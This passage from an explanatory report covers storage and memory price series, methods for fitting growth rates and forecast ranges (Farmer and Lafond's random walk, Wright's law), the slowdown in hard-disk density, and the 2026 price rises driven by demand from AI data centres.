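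A difference in units adds another small step in the series. McCallum calculated memory prices per binary megabyte (1,024 kilobytes). In January 1981, for example, 64 kilobytes cost $550, or $8,800 per megabyte. The Stanford file multiplies by 1,000 to get a price per gigabyte, which gives $8.8 million. Multiplying by 1,024 would give $9.0 million, about 2.4% more. The Amazon prices use the capacity printed on the product and don't have this offset, so memory would seem to get 2.4% more expensive at the join even if its price had not changed. When prices are falling 15% a year, that equals less than two months of decline, so it hardly matters over decades but could affect a comparison between 2024 and 2025. McCallum's disk prices use decimal megabytes and need no correction.

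The dates also differ in precision. A McCallum row is a price on one date, an Amazon row is the lowest price in a month, and the HBM figures are estimates for a quarter or a year. The file gives each an exact date so that it can be plotted. Month-to-month changes are meaningful only for the Amazon rows.

### A checklist for compilers

- Write down the rule for every choice: best product or average, type of price, product class, unit, number format, and nominal or constant dollars. Where the rule has to change, mark the year.
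- Record the source and product behind each value, and keep the original number next to any converted one. A reader can then find errors such as a logarithmic rate that someone copied as an ordinary percentage.
- Save a dated copy of every file. Ma and Patterson reprinted McCallum's memory prices as an appendix after his website closed.
- Name the version. The copy of McCallum's disk prices at Our World in Data dates from November 2023 and comes with his note that floppy drives are included, whereas the Stanford file leaves them out. Both are "McCallum's data", but they can give different answers.
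- Check the licence of each part. In the Stanford file, for example, permission to reuse Epoch AI's estimates doesn't extend to McCallum's prices.

A series used to settle a forecasting question needs stricter rules, because people who disagreed beforehand must be able to agree on the result. In late 2022 Backblaze predicted that disks would reach $0.01 per gigabyte in mid-2025, and expected drives of 22 or 24 terabytes to reach that price first. It specified "a stable street price", not a sale price, and gave Costco and Amazon as examples of shops. But it didn't name a data source or say how long a price had to last to count as stable.

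The available datasets measure different prices, so they could give different answers. IBM's average for 2025 was about $15 per terabyte, well above the target, but it covers every disk sold and is not a street price. The Stanford series is closer to what Backblaze meant, but it uses the cheapest eligible drive of any size, so one month's clearance offer could decide the outcome.

A question writer can avoid most such disputes by stating these details in advance:

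- the exact column of the exact file, including whether prices are nominal;
- the month or year that counts, and the date on which to read the value, since Stanford publishes a month's prices only after the month has ended and IBM's 2025 figures appeared in March 2026;
- whether later corrections count;
- a second source in case the first one closes, as McCallum's website did;
- a rule for unusual values, such as using the median of three months instead of a single month.

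The question must also suit how the series is built. A chart of the lowest price so far can never go up, so it can't be used to determine whether prices will rise. A matched-model index could miss a large improvement in new models if old models stayed at the same price.

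## Fitting a growth rate and putting a range on the forecast

IBM's average price for a terabyte of disk fell about 17% a year between 2008 and 2023. Extending that rate by two years gives $10.80 for 2025, with a 95% range of about $6 to $19. The actual price was about $15. The range comes from a formula that Farmer and Lafond tested on 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). An ordinary regression gives a much narrower range, which would have excluded the actual 2025 price. Even the wider range was too narrow for flash memory.

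### Several growth rates from one table

The prices, from Lauhoff and Decad, are in nominal dollars per terabyte. The table adds their natural logarithms and how much the logarithm changed each year:

| Year | Price | Logarithm of price | Change in logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $272 | 5.606 | – |
| 2009 | $170 | 5.136 | −0.470 |
| 2010 | $100 | 4.605 | −0.531 |
| 2011 | $100 | 4.605 | 0 |
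| 2012 | $100 | 4.605 | 0 |
| 2013 | $71 | 4.263 | −0.342 |
| 2014 | $61 | 4.111 | −0.152 |
| 2015 | $51 | 3.932 | −0.179 |
| 2016 | $39 | 3.664 | −0.268 |
| 2017 | $33 | 3.497 | −0.167 |
| 2018 | $28 | 3.332 | −0.164 |
| 2019 | $22.50 | 3.114 | −0.219 |
| 2020 | $18.80 | 2.934 | −0.180 |
| 2021 | $19.70 | 2.981 | +0.047 |
| 2022 | $15.50 | 2.741 | −0.240 |
| 2023 | $15.80 | 2.760 | +0.019 |

A log-linear fit finds the straight line that lies closest to the logarithms, y. The slope of that line is

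b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the year and the bars mark averages. For the disk prices this is −61.97 / 340, or −0.182. Since e^−0.182 is 0.833, the price fell 16.7% a year.

Other reasonable methods and periods give other rates:

| Method and period | Fall per year | Years for the price to halve | Price in 2033 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear fit, 2008–2023 | 16.7% | 3.8 | $2.55 |
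| End points, 2008 and 2023 | 17.3% | 3.7 | $2.37 |
| End points, 2012 and 2023 | 15.4% | 4.1 | $2.95 |
| End points, 2008 and 2010 | 39% | 1.4 | $0.11 |

The forecast can depend heavily on the period used to measure the rate, while the choice of method matters little here. Someone who measured the rate in 2010 and extended it to 2023 would have expected a terabyte to cost 15 cents, about a hundredth of the actual price.

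Published rates also need checking against the data. Lauhoff and Decad's summary says prices fell 17% a year from 2012 to 2023, but their table gives 15.4% from the end points and 15.7% from a fit. The later summaries by Lauhoff and Shahidi give 14% for the period to 2024 and 13% for that to 2025, which roughly match the prices.

### Whether prices return to the line

A regression also produces an error range, calculated from how far the prices lie from the line. For disks, the 95% range for the yearly fall in price is 15% to 18%. This range is valid only if each year's deviation from the line is temporary and unrelated to earlier deviations.

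The actual price in 2023 was $15.80, but the line passes through $12.20, so extending it means expecting the price to drop back to the line. The regression forecast for 2025 is $8.50, with a 95% range of $5.60 to $12.70. The actual price, about $15, is above that range.

Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of the price changes each year by a constant average, μ (the drift), plus a random shock, n. Each change starts from the latest price, with no tendency to return to an earlier trend line. When the price of disk rose from $18.80 to $19.70 in 2021, for example, the higher price became the new starting point. Farmer and Lafond found that this model forecast more accurately on average than a fitted line, especially over short periods.

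In a random walk, the best estimate of the drift μ is the average yearly change. This equals the total change divided by the number of years, so it depends only on the first and last values. For disks, μ is −0.190, which corresponds to the 17.3% yearly fall in the table.

For Epoch AI's chip prices, by contrast, fitting a line worked better than using only the end points, because the unusual mix of chips in the first quarter soon changed. A fitted line handles temporary deviations like this well, but the random walk is the better model if a deviation lasts, as when a factory process permanently lowers costs.

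The random walk also gives a wider 95% range for the trend itself. It puts the yearly fall in disk prices at 9% to 25%, compared with the regression's 15% to 18%.

### The error formula

For a random walk, the variance of the error in the forecast logarithm is

K² (τ + τ²/m)

K² is the variance of the yearly changes, m is the number of yearly changes in the data, and τ is the number of years ahead. The first term, τ, covers future shocks, since each year adds K² to the variance of the forecast error. The second term, τ²/m, covers the error in the drift, which is estimated as the average of the m changes and so has a variance of K²/m. Over τ years that error is multiplied by τ, so its variance is multiplied by τ². The two terms are equal when τ = m, which is when the forecast covers as many years as the data.

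The disk forecast for 2025 takes five steps:

1. Average the 15 yearly changes in the logarithm of the price, which gives −0.190.
2. Find their standard deviation, dividing the sum of squares by m − 1, or 14. This gives K = 0.169.
3. Add two years of drift to the last value: 2.760 − 2 × 0.190 = 2.381, and e^2.381 is $10.80. This is a median, so the model puts even odds on a higher or lower price.
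4. Apply the formula: 0.169² × (2 + 4/15) = 0.065. The square root, 0.255, is the standard deviation of the forecast error.
5. Multiply by 2.14 to get 0.547. The usual multiplier for a 95% range is 1.96, but K is itself an estimate, so Farmer and Lafond used the wider Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Since e^0.547 is 1.73, the range runs from $10.80 / 1.73 to $10.80 × 1.73, or $6.30 to $18.70.

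The table shows the same calculation for other years. Its fourth column includes a correction for correlated shocks.

| Year | Median forecast | 95% range | 95% range with correction | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.10 | $9.00–$19.00 | $9.00–$19.00 | $16 |
| 2025 | $10.80 | $6.30–$18.70 | $5.60–$20.90 | About $15 |
| 2028 | $6.10 | $2.40–$15.60 | $1.80–$20.80 | – |
| 2033 | $2.40 | $0.54–$10.40 | $0.33–$17.20 | – |

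For a forecast ten years ahead, the range without the correction is a factor of 4.4 each way, so its top is about 19 times its bottom. Future shocks account for 60% of the variance, and uncertainty about the drift accounts for the other 40%. The regression would have given a factor of only 1.6 each way.

A forecaster in early 2024 could have used the same figures to estimate the probability that IBM's average for 2025 would be $10 or less. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, which is 0.31 standard deviations below the forecast of 2.381. Under the t distribution, that gives a probability of about 38%.

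A short series produces a range too wide to be useful. In 2013, a forecaster using IBM's data would have had only five yearly changes, which averaged a 24% fall and varied a lot. The forecast for 2023 would have been $4.80, with a 95% range from 10 cents to $232. Epoch AI's series for AI chips covers less than three years, so it has the same weakness.

Adding the 2024 and 2025 prices to the disk series lowers the average yearly fall to 15.7%. Extending that rate from the 2025 price of $15 gives a forecast of about $2.70 for 2035. The 95% range without the correction is $0.70 to $11. These figures leave out the price rises of 2026.

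### Correlated shocks

The basic formula is valid only if shocks are independent. In practice, a year of unusually fast progress may make another more likely. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θ v(t − 1)

The v terms are independent shocks, and θ is the share of last year's shock that returns this year. The variance of the forecast error becomes

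K² / (1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

With θ = 0, this reduces to the basic formula. Farmer and Lafond found that θ = 0.63 best matched the errors across their technologies, and the table uses that value. The correction makes almost no difference one year ahead, but at ten years it raises the factor from 4.4 to 7.3. The top of the 2033 range is then above the 2023 price, and the probability that disk will be no cheaper in 2033 than in 2023 rises from about 1% to about 3%.

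It is unclear whether disk prices need the correction. With θ = 0.63, the correlation between one year's change and the next should be about 0.45, but in IBM's data it is 0.02. Farmer and Lafond's own estimate of θ for hard disks was −0.15. But they used one value for every technology because series this short can't give a reliable estimate of θ.

IBM's prices are yearly averages, which is also a reason to expect some correlation between yearly changes, because averaging can create it even when the underlying shocks are independent. The corrected range is safer for forecasts more than two or three years ahead, but it is still approximate because the formula becomes accurate only with longer series. Farmer and Lafond call it excellent above 30 yearly changes.

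### The same method on flash memory

A second test uses IBM's flash prices, which fell from $3,333 per terabyte in 2008 to $50 in 2023, or 24% a year. K is 0.185 for this series. The forecast for 2025 is $29, with a 95% range of $16 to $52, or $14 to $59 with the correction. Lauhoff and Shahidi put the actual price between $66 and $70, which is above both ranges.

The forecast had already missed in 2024, when flash cost $75 and the top of the range was $57. A 95% range should miss about one time in twenty, so one miss doesn't refute the method. But even with the correction, the probability of a price of $66 or more in 2025 was only about 1 in 80 under the model.

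The starting point was a large part of the problem. The price of flash fell 47% in 2023, from $95 to $50, then rose by half the following year, but the random walk treats a fall like that as permanent. A regression would have started from $59, the value of its line in 2023, but would still have forecast only $36 for 2025, with a range of $24 to $54. Both methods extended the long decline, and neither allowed for a rebound this large.

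A forecaster can't tell from the price alone whether an unusual year's departure from the trend will last. If the latest price is far from the trend, it is worth forecasting from both the latest price and the fitted line, and treating the gap between them as extra uncertainty.

### Tests on many technologies

Two forecasts are too few to judge a method, so Farmer and Lafond pooled data on many technologies. They started with 66 series, including chemicals, energy, food and computer hardware, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

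They then hindcast, making forecasts from past data as if the later years were unknown. At each point in a series, they estimated μ and K from the previous five yearly changes, forecast every later year and recorded the errors. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

Errors for milk and transistors aren't directly comparable, because transistor costs vary far more. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's K and by the growth in error that the formula predicts for that forecast horizon. If the formula is right, the scaled errors for all technologies and horizons should follow the same t distribution.

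The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but without the correction for correlated shocks, the predicted squared errors were too small by a factor of about two. With θ = 0.63, the results fitted the t distribution well, but this is weaker evidence for the method because Farmer and Lafond chose that value to match the errors. Averaging the values of θ from individual series gave only 0.25, which their tests rejected. The higher value may therefore be compensating for other problems, such as drifts that change over time. Still, it matched the errors at nearly every horizon from 1 to 20 years, which fitting a single number did not guarantee.

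Forecast errors fell steadily as the number of yearly changes used rose to 16, the longest window reported in detail. For these technologies, then, the benefit of more data outweighed the risk that old data were out of date.

Progress tended to be slower than forecast at longer horizons. The bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead, and few series were long enough to test beyond that. The disk and flash forecasts for 2025 were also too optimistic.

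Technologies that improve faster also tend to be less predictable. Farmer and Lafond's linear fit is

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in the logarithm of cost)

For IBM's disk prices, this relation gives a K of 0.16, close to the measured 0.17, but for transistors it gives 0.40 when the measured value was 0.24. It can therefore provide only a rough K when a series is too short to estimate one. For example, Epoch AI's figure of 49% annual growth in performance per dollar means the logarithm of cost falls by 0.40 a year, which implies a K of about 0.32, nearly twice the figure for disks.

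### The Performance Curve Database and what it leaves out

Most of the series came from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and colleagues built at the Santa Fe Institute. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used 62 technologies from it, with 10 to 39 years of data each. Each technology needed at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production figures, in a unit whose meaning did not change. The figures came from research articles, government reports and market research.

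The database's own website appears to be offline. The easiest replacement is Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023), a copy of Farmer and Lafond's data covering 1929 to 2013. It has costs but no production figures, so it can't be used to test Wright's law. Its units were chosen to make the chart readable, which doesn't affect growth rates but means that cost levels can't be meaningfully compared across series. The original data providers' licences still apply.

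The data behind *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* were on the same website, but Koh and Magee's 2006 article also contains them.

The database favours technologies that succeeded. Disk, flash and tape have long price series partly because they survived. A product that fails in its third year never builds up ten years of price data, and researchers have little reason to publish a cost curve for it. Lauhoff and Decad mention an archival optical disc format that was discontinued in 2023.

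Lafond, Bailey and colleagues acknowledge in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) that the database is not a representative sample. It consists of curves that other researchers had already published, and the curves for many of the chemicals come from one 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group.

Farmer and Lafond also tested only the 53 technologies they judged to have improved, dropping 13 others that included nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize. They judged improvement from each complete series, including the years that their hindcasts treated as unknown, so a real forecaster would not have known which technologies to drop. Their results therefore show how well trends forecast technologies that do improve, but give little evidence about whether a new technology will improve.

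The results hold for random halves of the sample, but this check can't detect bias from technologies that were never in it. That bias probably matters little for disk or ordinary memory, whose prices have fallen for decades. It matters more for a new kind of chip or storage with only a few years of data.

### Wright's law

Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aircraft, in which Theodore Wright found that cost fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. As a formula,

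cost = a × (cumulative production)^−w

where a is a constant and the fall per doubling is 1 − 2^−w. For solar panels it has been about 20% for more than four decades, according to Our World in Data.

Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law against five alternatives. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Goddard's law, which links cost to annual production and so measures economies of scale. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year delay and two formulas that combined simpler laws.

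Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short periods. One of the combined formulas, from the economist William Nordhaus, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was left out of the final comparison. Its extra parameters had let it fit random variation in the past data. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

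Wright's and Moore's laws performed alike because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose cost falls as e^(−ct) and cumulative production grows as e^(rt). Then t equals the logarithm of cumulative production divided by r, and substituting this into the cost formula gives

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−c/r)

This is Wright's law with w = c/r. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Lafond and colleagues estimated c, r and w separately for 51 technologies, so it is possible to check the relation:

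| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost (c) | Yearly rise in log cumulative production (r) | c/r | w, estimated directly | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 0.593 | 0.608 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 47% |
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| DRAM | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |

The two estimates of w are close in every row. Cumulative production grows almost smoothly even when annual production jumps around, because each year adds only part of the total. This makes experience hard to distinguish from the passage of time. For hard disks, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.31 for annual production but 0.13 for cumulative production.

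Lafond and colleagues also derived an error formula for Wright's law, which is the same as the one for Moore's law when production grows at a constant rate. In their hindcasts, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, even though they gave it the true production figures for the forecast years. A real forecaster has to predict production as well, which could easily erase that advantage.

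Measuring past production is difficult too. IBM's table starts in 2008, long after the first disks shipped. If we ignore earlier production, cumulative capacity shipped grew 89-fold by the end of 2023, and the price fell 36% with each doubling. Lafond and colleagues estimated missing production by assuming that it had always grown at its average rate in the known years. For IBM's disk data, their method gives about 930 exabytes before 2008 and a price fall of 55% per doubling. It probably overstates early production, because shipments grew 60% in 2009 but only 13% a year over the whole period. The true price fall per doubling is likely between 36% and 55%.

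Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts if production stops growing. If disk shipments stayed at their 2025 level of about 1,645 exabytes a year, the total shipped since 2008, roughly 14,000 exabytes, would take eight and a half years to double. Under Wright's law, a price fall of 36% per doubling would then average only about 5% a year, whereas Moore's law would still predict 17%.

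Wright's law is therefore more useful for estimating the effects of a change in demand, such as how a boom in AI spending might affect chip prices. But these estimates are correct only if higher production causes costs to fall. Lower costs can also increase production, because cheaper products sell in larger numbers. For a forecast that assumes current conditions will continue, Moore's law is easier to use and about as accurate.

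Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* reviews a decade of this research. The chapter cites unfinished work on how predictably new technologies spread. Forecasts based on Wright's law need such results because they depend on future production.

### Curves that bend and progress that jumps

All these methods assume a constant average rate. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tested this assumption on six measures of storage, data transmission and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. The tests rejected a constant rate for all six in favour of accelerating growth.

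The best replacement for the straight line was less clear. The study compared three alternatives: two straight segments with different slopes, a curve whose growth rate grows exponentially, and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. All three fitted the past closely, but their extrapolations diverged widely. The two segments scored best for five of the six measures when extra parameters were penalised, but the margins were too small to be conclusive. The curve that reaches infinity can't hold indefinitely, since infinite performance is physically impossible.

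For a forecast of ten or twenty years, a constant rate fitted to recent decades is usually safer than a rate that changes over time. A changing rate needs at least one more parameter, whose effect on the forecast grows with every year ahead. Disk prices have recently fallen more slowly than before, so they give no reason to expect acceleration.

Progress can also come in jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the top 1% of new products reached. They counted a rise of at least 26% as a substantial advance. About 78% of runs of such advances lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year contributed 79% of the total gain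 on average.

Some of that concentration comes from the method. Choosing periods that begin with a large gain makes the first year look important, and a record that can never fall will show flat stretches and steps. But the jumps still matter when a series is short, because three years of data may contain one jump or none, and the estimated growth rate will depend heavily on which.

Farmer and Lafond used simulations to check how much occasional large shocks would affect their error formula. The shocks raised errors mainly over short periods and made little difference over long ones, so the range on a ten-year forecast is less sensitive to them than the range on a one-year forecast.

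M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the next advance, this time for 204 capabilities. They compared models that used only the past record with models that added 20 indicators of the product mix, competition between manufacturers and changes in the range on sale. The indicators didn't improve the forecasts. M'Hamdi and Jeong had no data on prices or quantities sold, which might have helped, but this is another case where a simple trend was hard to beat.

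A lasting change in the trend causes larger forecast errors than a jump. Farmer and Lafond argued that such changes are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting, but hard disks are an exception. In Farmer and Lafond's data, disk costs fell 44% a year over 20 yearly values, with a K of 0.32. Applying those figures to IBM's 2008 price of $272 per terabyte gives a forecast of 5 cents per terabyte for 2023. Even with the correction for correlated shocks, the 95% range reaches only about $5, well below the actual price of $15.80.

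## Telling when a trend has changed

The areal density of hard disks grew about 40% a year in the late 2000s, slowed around 2010, and averaged only 6% a year from 2012 to 2023. Forecasters were slow to adjust and kept projecting growth of 15% to 40%. Density rose by half between 2023 and 2025, so the trend may have changed again, but two years of data are too few to tell. Prices are currently a poor guide to the technology, because disks became much more expensive in 2026 while density was still improving.

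### Two forecasts that missed

In *After Hard Drives* (2009), Kryder and a doctoral student, Chang Soo Kim, compared 13 technologies that might replace the hard disk by 2020. To estimate what disks themselves would offer by then, they assumed that density would keep growing about 40% a year. At that rate, a drive with two 2.5-inch disks would hold about 40 terabytes and cost about $40 by 2020.

Press accounts differ on the capacity. PhysOrg's *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009) gives more than 14 terabytes, and The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* gives more than 40. The paper's abstract gives 40, and a rough calculation supports that figure. The best 2.5-inch disks of 2014 held 667 gigabytes each, according to The Register, when the highest density on sale was 900 gigabits per square inch. At the density that 40% growth implies for 2020, two such disks would hold about 32 terabytes.

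That density follows from IBM's figure of 380 gigabits per square inch for 2008. Growth of 40% a year for twelve years would have multiplied it by 57, to about 21,500. The best disks of 2020 had 1,300, about a seventeenth as much, because growth had averaged 11% a year. By 2014 the forecast was already out of reach, since going from 500 gigabytes per disk to 20 terabytes in six years would have taken growth of 85% a year.

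The 40% assumption was reasonable when Kryder and Kim made it, since density in IBM's table rose 39% between 2008 and 2009. The assumption turned out to be wrong, and so their projection was far off. But their main conclusion, that solid-state memory would struggle to match disks on cost per terabyte, held up. In 2020 flash cost $129 per terabyte and disk $18.80.

The science writer Brian Hayes made a bolder extrapolation in 2002, after disk capacity had doubled every year for five years. At that rate, drives would go from 120 gigabytes to 120 terabytes by about 2012. Hayes (2016) revisited this forecast in *Where's My Petabyte Disk Drive?*. Four more doublings would have led to almost 2,000 terabytes by 2016, but the largest drives that year held 10.

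Hayes argued that the earlier surge needed more explaining than the slowdown. More sensitive read heads and a new way of arranging the bits had sped up density growth in the 1990s and early 2000s, and he thought it had since returned to the "more sedate levels of the 1970s and 80s". This understates the slowdown, because density grew around 25% a year in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Computer History Museum, but only 8% a year in the five years to 2016.

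Hayes then extrapolated from half a century of data, over which density had risen tenfold about every seven years. This suggested a 1,000-terabyte drive by about 2031, though he wanted "big error bars" on that estimate. That rate, 39% a year, implies drives of about 270 terabytes in 2026, but the largest now hold about 40. Using 50 years of data instead of five made the forecast less extreme, but it still missed the slowdown that had already begun.

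### Why density growth slowed

A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains. Higher density requires smaller patches, and a patch with too few grains produces a noisy signal, so the grains must shrink too. But heat can flip the magnetisation of a very small grain and erase the data, which becomes a serious problem when grains are about ten nanometres in diameter. Other materials hold their magnetisation more firmly, but an ordinary write head can't produce a field strong enough to write to them.

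Disk makers had already got past one barrier of this kind. Density stalled just above 100 gigabits per square inch while the magnetisation of each bit lay flat along the disk. It grew about 40% a year once manufacturers switched to perpendicular recording, which stands the bits upright, according to Fuji Electric's *Magnetic Recording Media* (2011). In a slide presentation, Kryder (2006) expected this method to last until density reached between 500 and 1,000 gigabits per square inch, when disks would need another innovation. Density passed 500 in 2009 but didn't reach 1,000 until 2015, so growth slowed roughly where he had expected the method to run out.

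The planned successor was heat-assisted recording. A laser briefly heats a spot on the disk, which makes its very stable material easy to write to, and the bit becomes stable again as the spot cools. *Hard Drive Directions* (Anderson, 2009) presented this as the next step in a Seagate roadmap that still assumed growth of 40% a year.

Heat-assisted drives arrived about 16 years late. *The Medium-Term Prospects for Long-Term Storage Systems* (Rosenthal, 2016) reproduced a 2008 Seagate roadmap that scheduled them for 2009. By 2016 an industry roadmap had moved them to 2017. Rosenthal reported on DSHR's Blog in June 2026 that Seagate began shipping them in quantity only in early 2025. He attributed such delays to the steep rise, as a technology nears its physical limits, in the cost of turning a laboratory demonstration into a mass-produced product.

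Industry consolidation may also have slowed density growth. By 2016 only three disk makers remained, with Western Digital at 42% of the market, Seagate at 37% and Toshiba at 21%. Rosenthal counted consolidation among the risks to industry projections, but there is little direct evidence that it had this effect. Consolidation could equally be a result of weak demand, since IBM's table shows disk revenue falling from $34.0 billion in 2008 to $26.8 billion in 2016.

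The slowdown began before the 2011 floods in Thailand, which are often blamed for it. The floods nearly halved the supply of disks, and prices almost doubled before slowly coming down. But Rosenthal argued that the slowdown had started in 2010, citing a chart of disk costs by Preeti Gupta of the University of California, Santa Cruz. IBM's density figures support this, with growth falling from 39% in 2009 to 20% in 2010. The floods also can't explain why density hardly grew ten years later.

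How much the slowdown raised disk prices depends on how fast they would have fallen without it. Rosenthal projected from Gupta's chart that disk would cost 130 to 300 times as much in 2020 as under the old trend. That range seems to assume costs would have kept falling about 50% a year. If they had instead fallen 30% to 40% a year from 2010, the historical range Rosenthal himself gave, IBM's actual price for 2020 would be 7 to 31 times the price under that trend.

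### Roadmaps against products

Industry roadmaps kept projecting faster growth than products achieved. Lauhoff and Decad compared the two in 2024:

| Technology | Yearly density growth in roadmaps | Yearly density growth in products since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | 15% | 4% |
| Flash | 43% | 33% |
| Tape | 34% | 21% |

The summary in the same slides lists 6% for disk instead of 4%. The 4% figure matches conventional drives from 2012 to 2022, and the 6% figure matches the best drive of any type from 2012 to 2023. Both are far below 15%.

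This table compares future plans with past results, so it suggests optimism but doesn't prove it. Forecasts whose target dates have passed are a fairer test. Two examples are the research firm IHS's forecast from about 2012, reported in Advanced Television's *Hard drive densities doubling by 2016*, and the industry consortium's 2014 roadmap, in AIwire.

| Forecast | Yearly growth assumed | Target year | Forecast density (gigabits per square inch) | Actual density | Forecast divided by actual |
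|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kryder and Kim's rate, from 2008 | 40% | 2020 | 21,500 | 1,300 | 17 |
| IHS | 19% | 2016 | 1,800 | 1,100 | 1.6 |
| Industry consortium | 30% | 2025 | 10,000 | about 2,130 | 4.7 |

All three were too high, and the longer forecasts had larger errors, though IHS correctly forecast 900 gigabits for the following year. A roadmap is therefore usually better as an upper estimate than as a central one. The 2022 disk roadmap in Lauhoff and Decad's comparison is an exception. Its 15% growth rate, starting from 1,300 gigabits, would have led to about 1,980 in 2025, and the best drives did slightly better.

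### The rise since 2023

The density of the best disks rose from 1,400 gigabits per square inch in 2023 to about 1,800 in 2024 and 2,130 in 2025. This is 23% a year, about four times the growth rate of the previous decade. Heat-assisted recording is the likely reason, and Rosenthal thinks it could speed up density growth significantly. Seagate has started shipping 40-terabyte drives that use it.

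Long-run averages barely show the change. Lauhoff and Shahidi calculated growth of 8.5% a year from 2012 to 2025, but a label on one of their charts gives about 11%. The higher figure matches a calculation that starts in 2008, which includes three faster years.

The random-walk error formula from the previous section can test whether the rise is unusual. Using the yearly changes from 2012 to 2023, it gives a median forecast of about 1,570 for 2025, with a 95% range of 1,270 to 1,930, and the actual figure is above that range. Starting in 2008 instead gives a median of 1,670 and a range of 1,220 to 2,280, which includes the actual figure. Whether the rise is unusual therefore depends on how much of the earlier, faster growth the forecaster includes.

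Even if the slow trend has ended, two years is too short to estimate the new one well. A new recording method can bring one large gain and then improve slowly. The data also include only the best product, so the recorded density jumps as soon as one advanced drive ships, however few customers buy it. The starting point is uncertain too, and growth was 33% a year instead of 23% if measured from the best conventional drive of 2023, at 1,200 gigabits.

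Two more years of data would make it much easier to tell whether the trend has changed. If density returns to growing 6% a year, it will be about 2,400 in 2027, but if it keeps growing 23% a year, it will be about 3,200. Western Digital's plans suggest faster growth. The company expects to ship its first heat-assisted drives in volume in the first half of 2027, according to 鲍's *西部数据电话会*, a report on its October 2026 earnings call. Customers are due to start testing a version with eleven 5-terabyte disks later that year. Given the history of heat-assisted recording, these dates may slip.

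### Prices rose while density improved

Disk density rose 52% from 2023 to 2025, which would have cut the price per terabyte by 34% if the cost of making a square inch of disk had stayed the same. IBM's average price fell only about 5%. Flash density nearly doubled, to about 18,600 gigabits per square inch, but the price of flash rose 32% to 40%.

Disk prices rose mainly because of demand from AI data centres. *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (TechNews, 2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported that by June 2026 the contract price of disks had risen for five quarters in a row. Manufacturers were supplying data centres first, which left too few ordinary drives. In September, *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that disks and solid-state drives had both doubled in price. In November, *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled* (Loynds, 2026)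 gave a second cause, a disruption to supplies of helium, the gas inside many large drives.

Manufacturers' average prices rose much less. Western Digital's price per terabyte was 28% higher in the quarter it reported in October than a year earlier. Large customers often buy under long contracts, which probably explains much of the gap. A 28% rise from IBM's 2025 average of $15 would bring the price to about $19, roughly what it was in 2020.

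Flash prices may be close to their peak. At the start of October, TrendForce expected contract prices to rise 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (Evertiq, 2026). A month later, *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (Han, 2026) reported that suppliers said prices could rise no further, after about 18 months of increases. TrendForce has since cut its fourth-quarter forecast to a rise of 8% to 13%. It expects prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 because Chinese cloud companies have reduced their orders, according to *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, November 30, 2026).

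The same Korean report gives a price for immediate delivery of $13.79 per 512 gigabits of flash on November 23, or about $215 per terabyte. That is three times IBM's average for 2025. The two prices cover different products and kinds of sale, so the true increase could be smaller, but flash is still very expensive by recent standards.

Ordinary DRAM remains scarce. In October, TrendForce forecast that prices would rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter. In its main scenario, it now expects prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

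Tracking density as well as price helps distinguish a technical slowdown from a supply shortage. When engineers run into a physical limit, density stalls and prices fall more slowly, as happened with disks in the 2010s. If demand outruns supply instead, prices can rise while density keeps growing, and a forecaster who looked only at prices might wrongly conclude that storage technology had stopped improving.

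The shortage still matters for anyone forecasting what a budget will buy. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and flash would take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Total spending would rise 50% in 2027, but these shares imply that spending on everything except memory would fall about 9%. The later cuts to TrendForce's price forecasts make a drop that large less likely.

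High prices could also last longer than they would in an ordinary shortage. Western Digital told investors that it would spend on denser disks and factory automation, not on capacity to make more drives. Its seven largest customers have indicated their demand as far ahead as 2030 or 2031. The extra revenue from high prices may help density grow faster, but supply will respond slowly to demand if it can grow only through density.

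### Rolling rates and fits with a break

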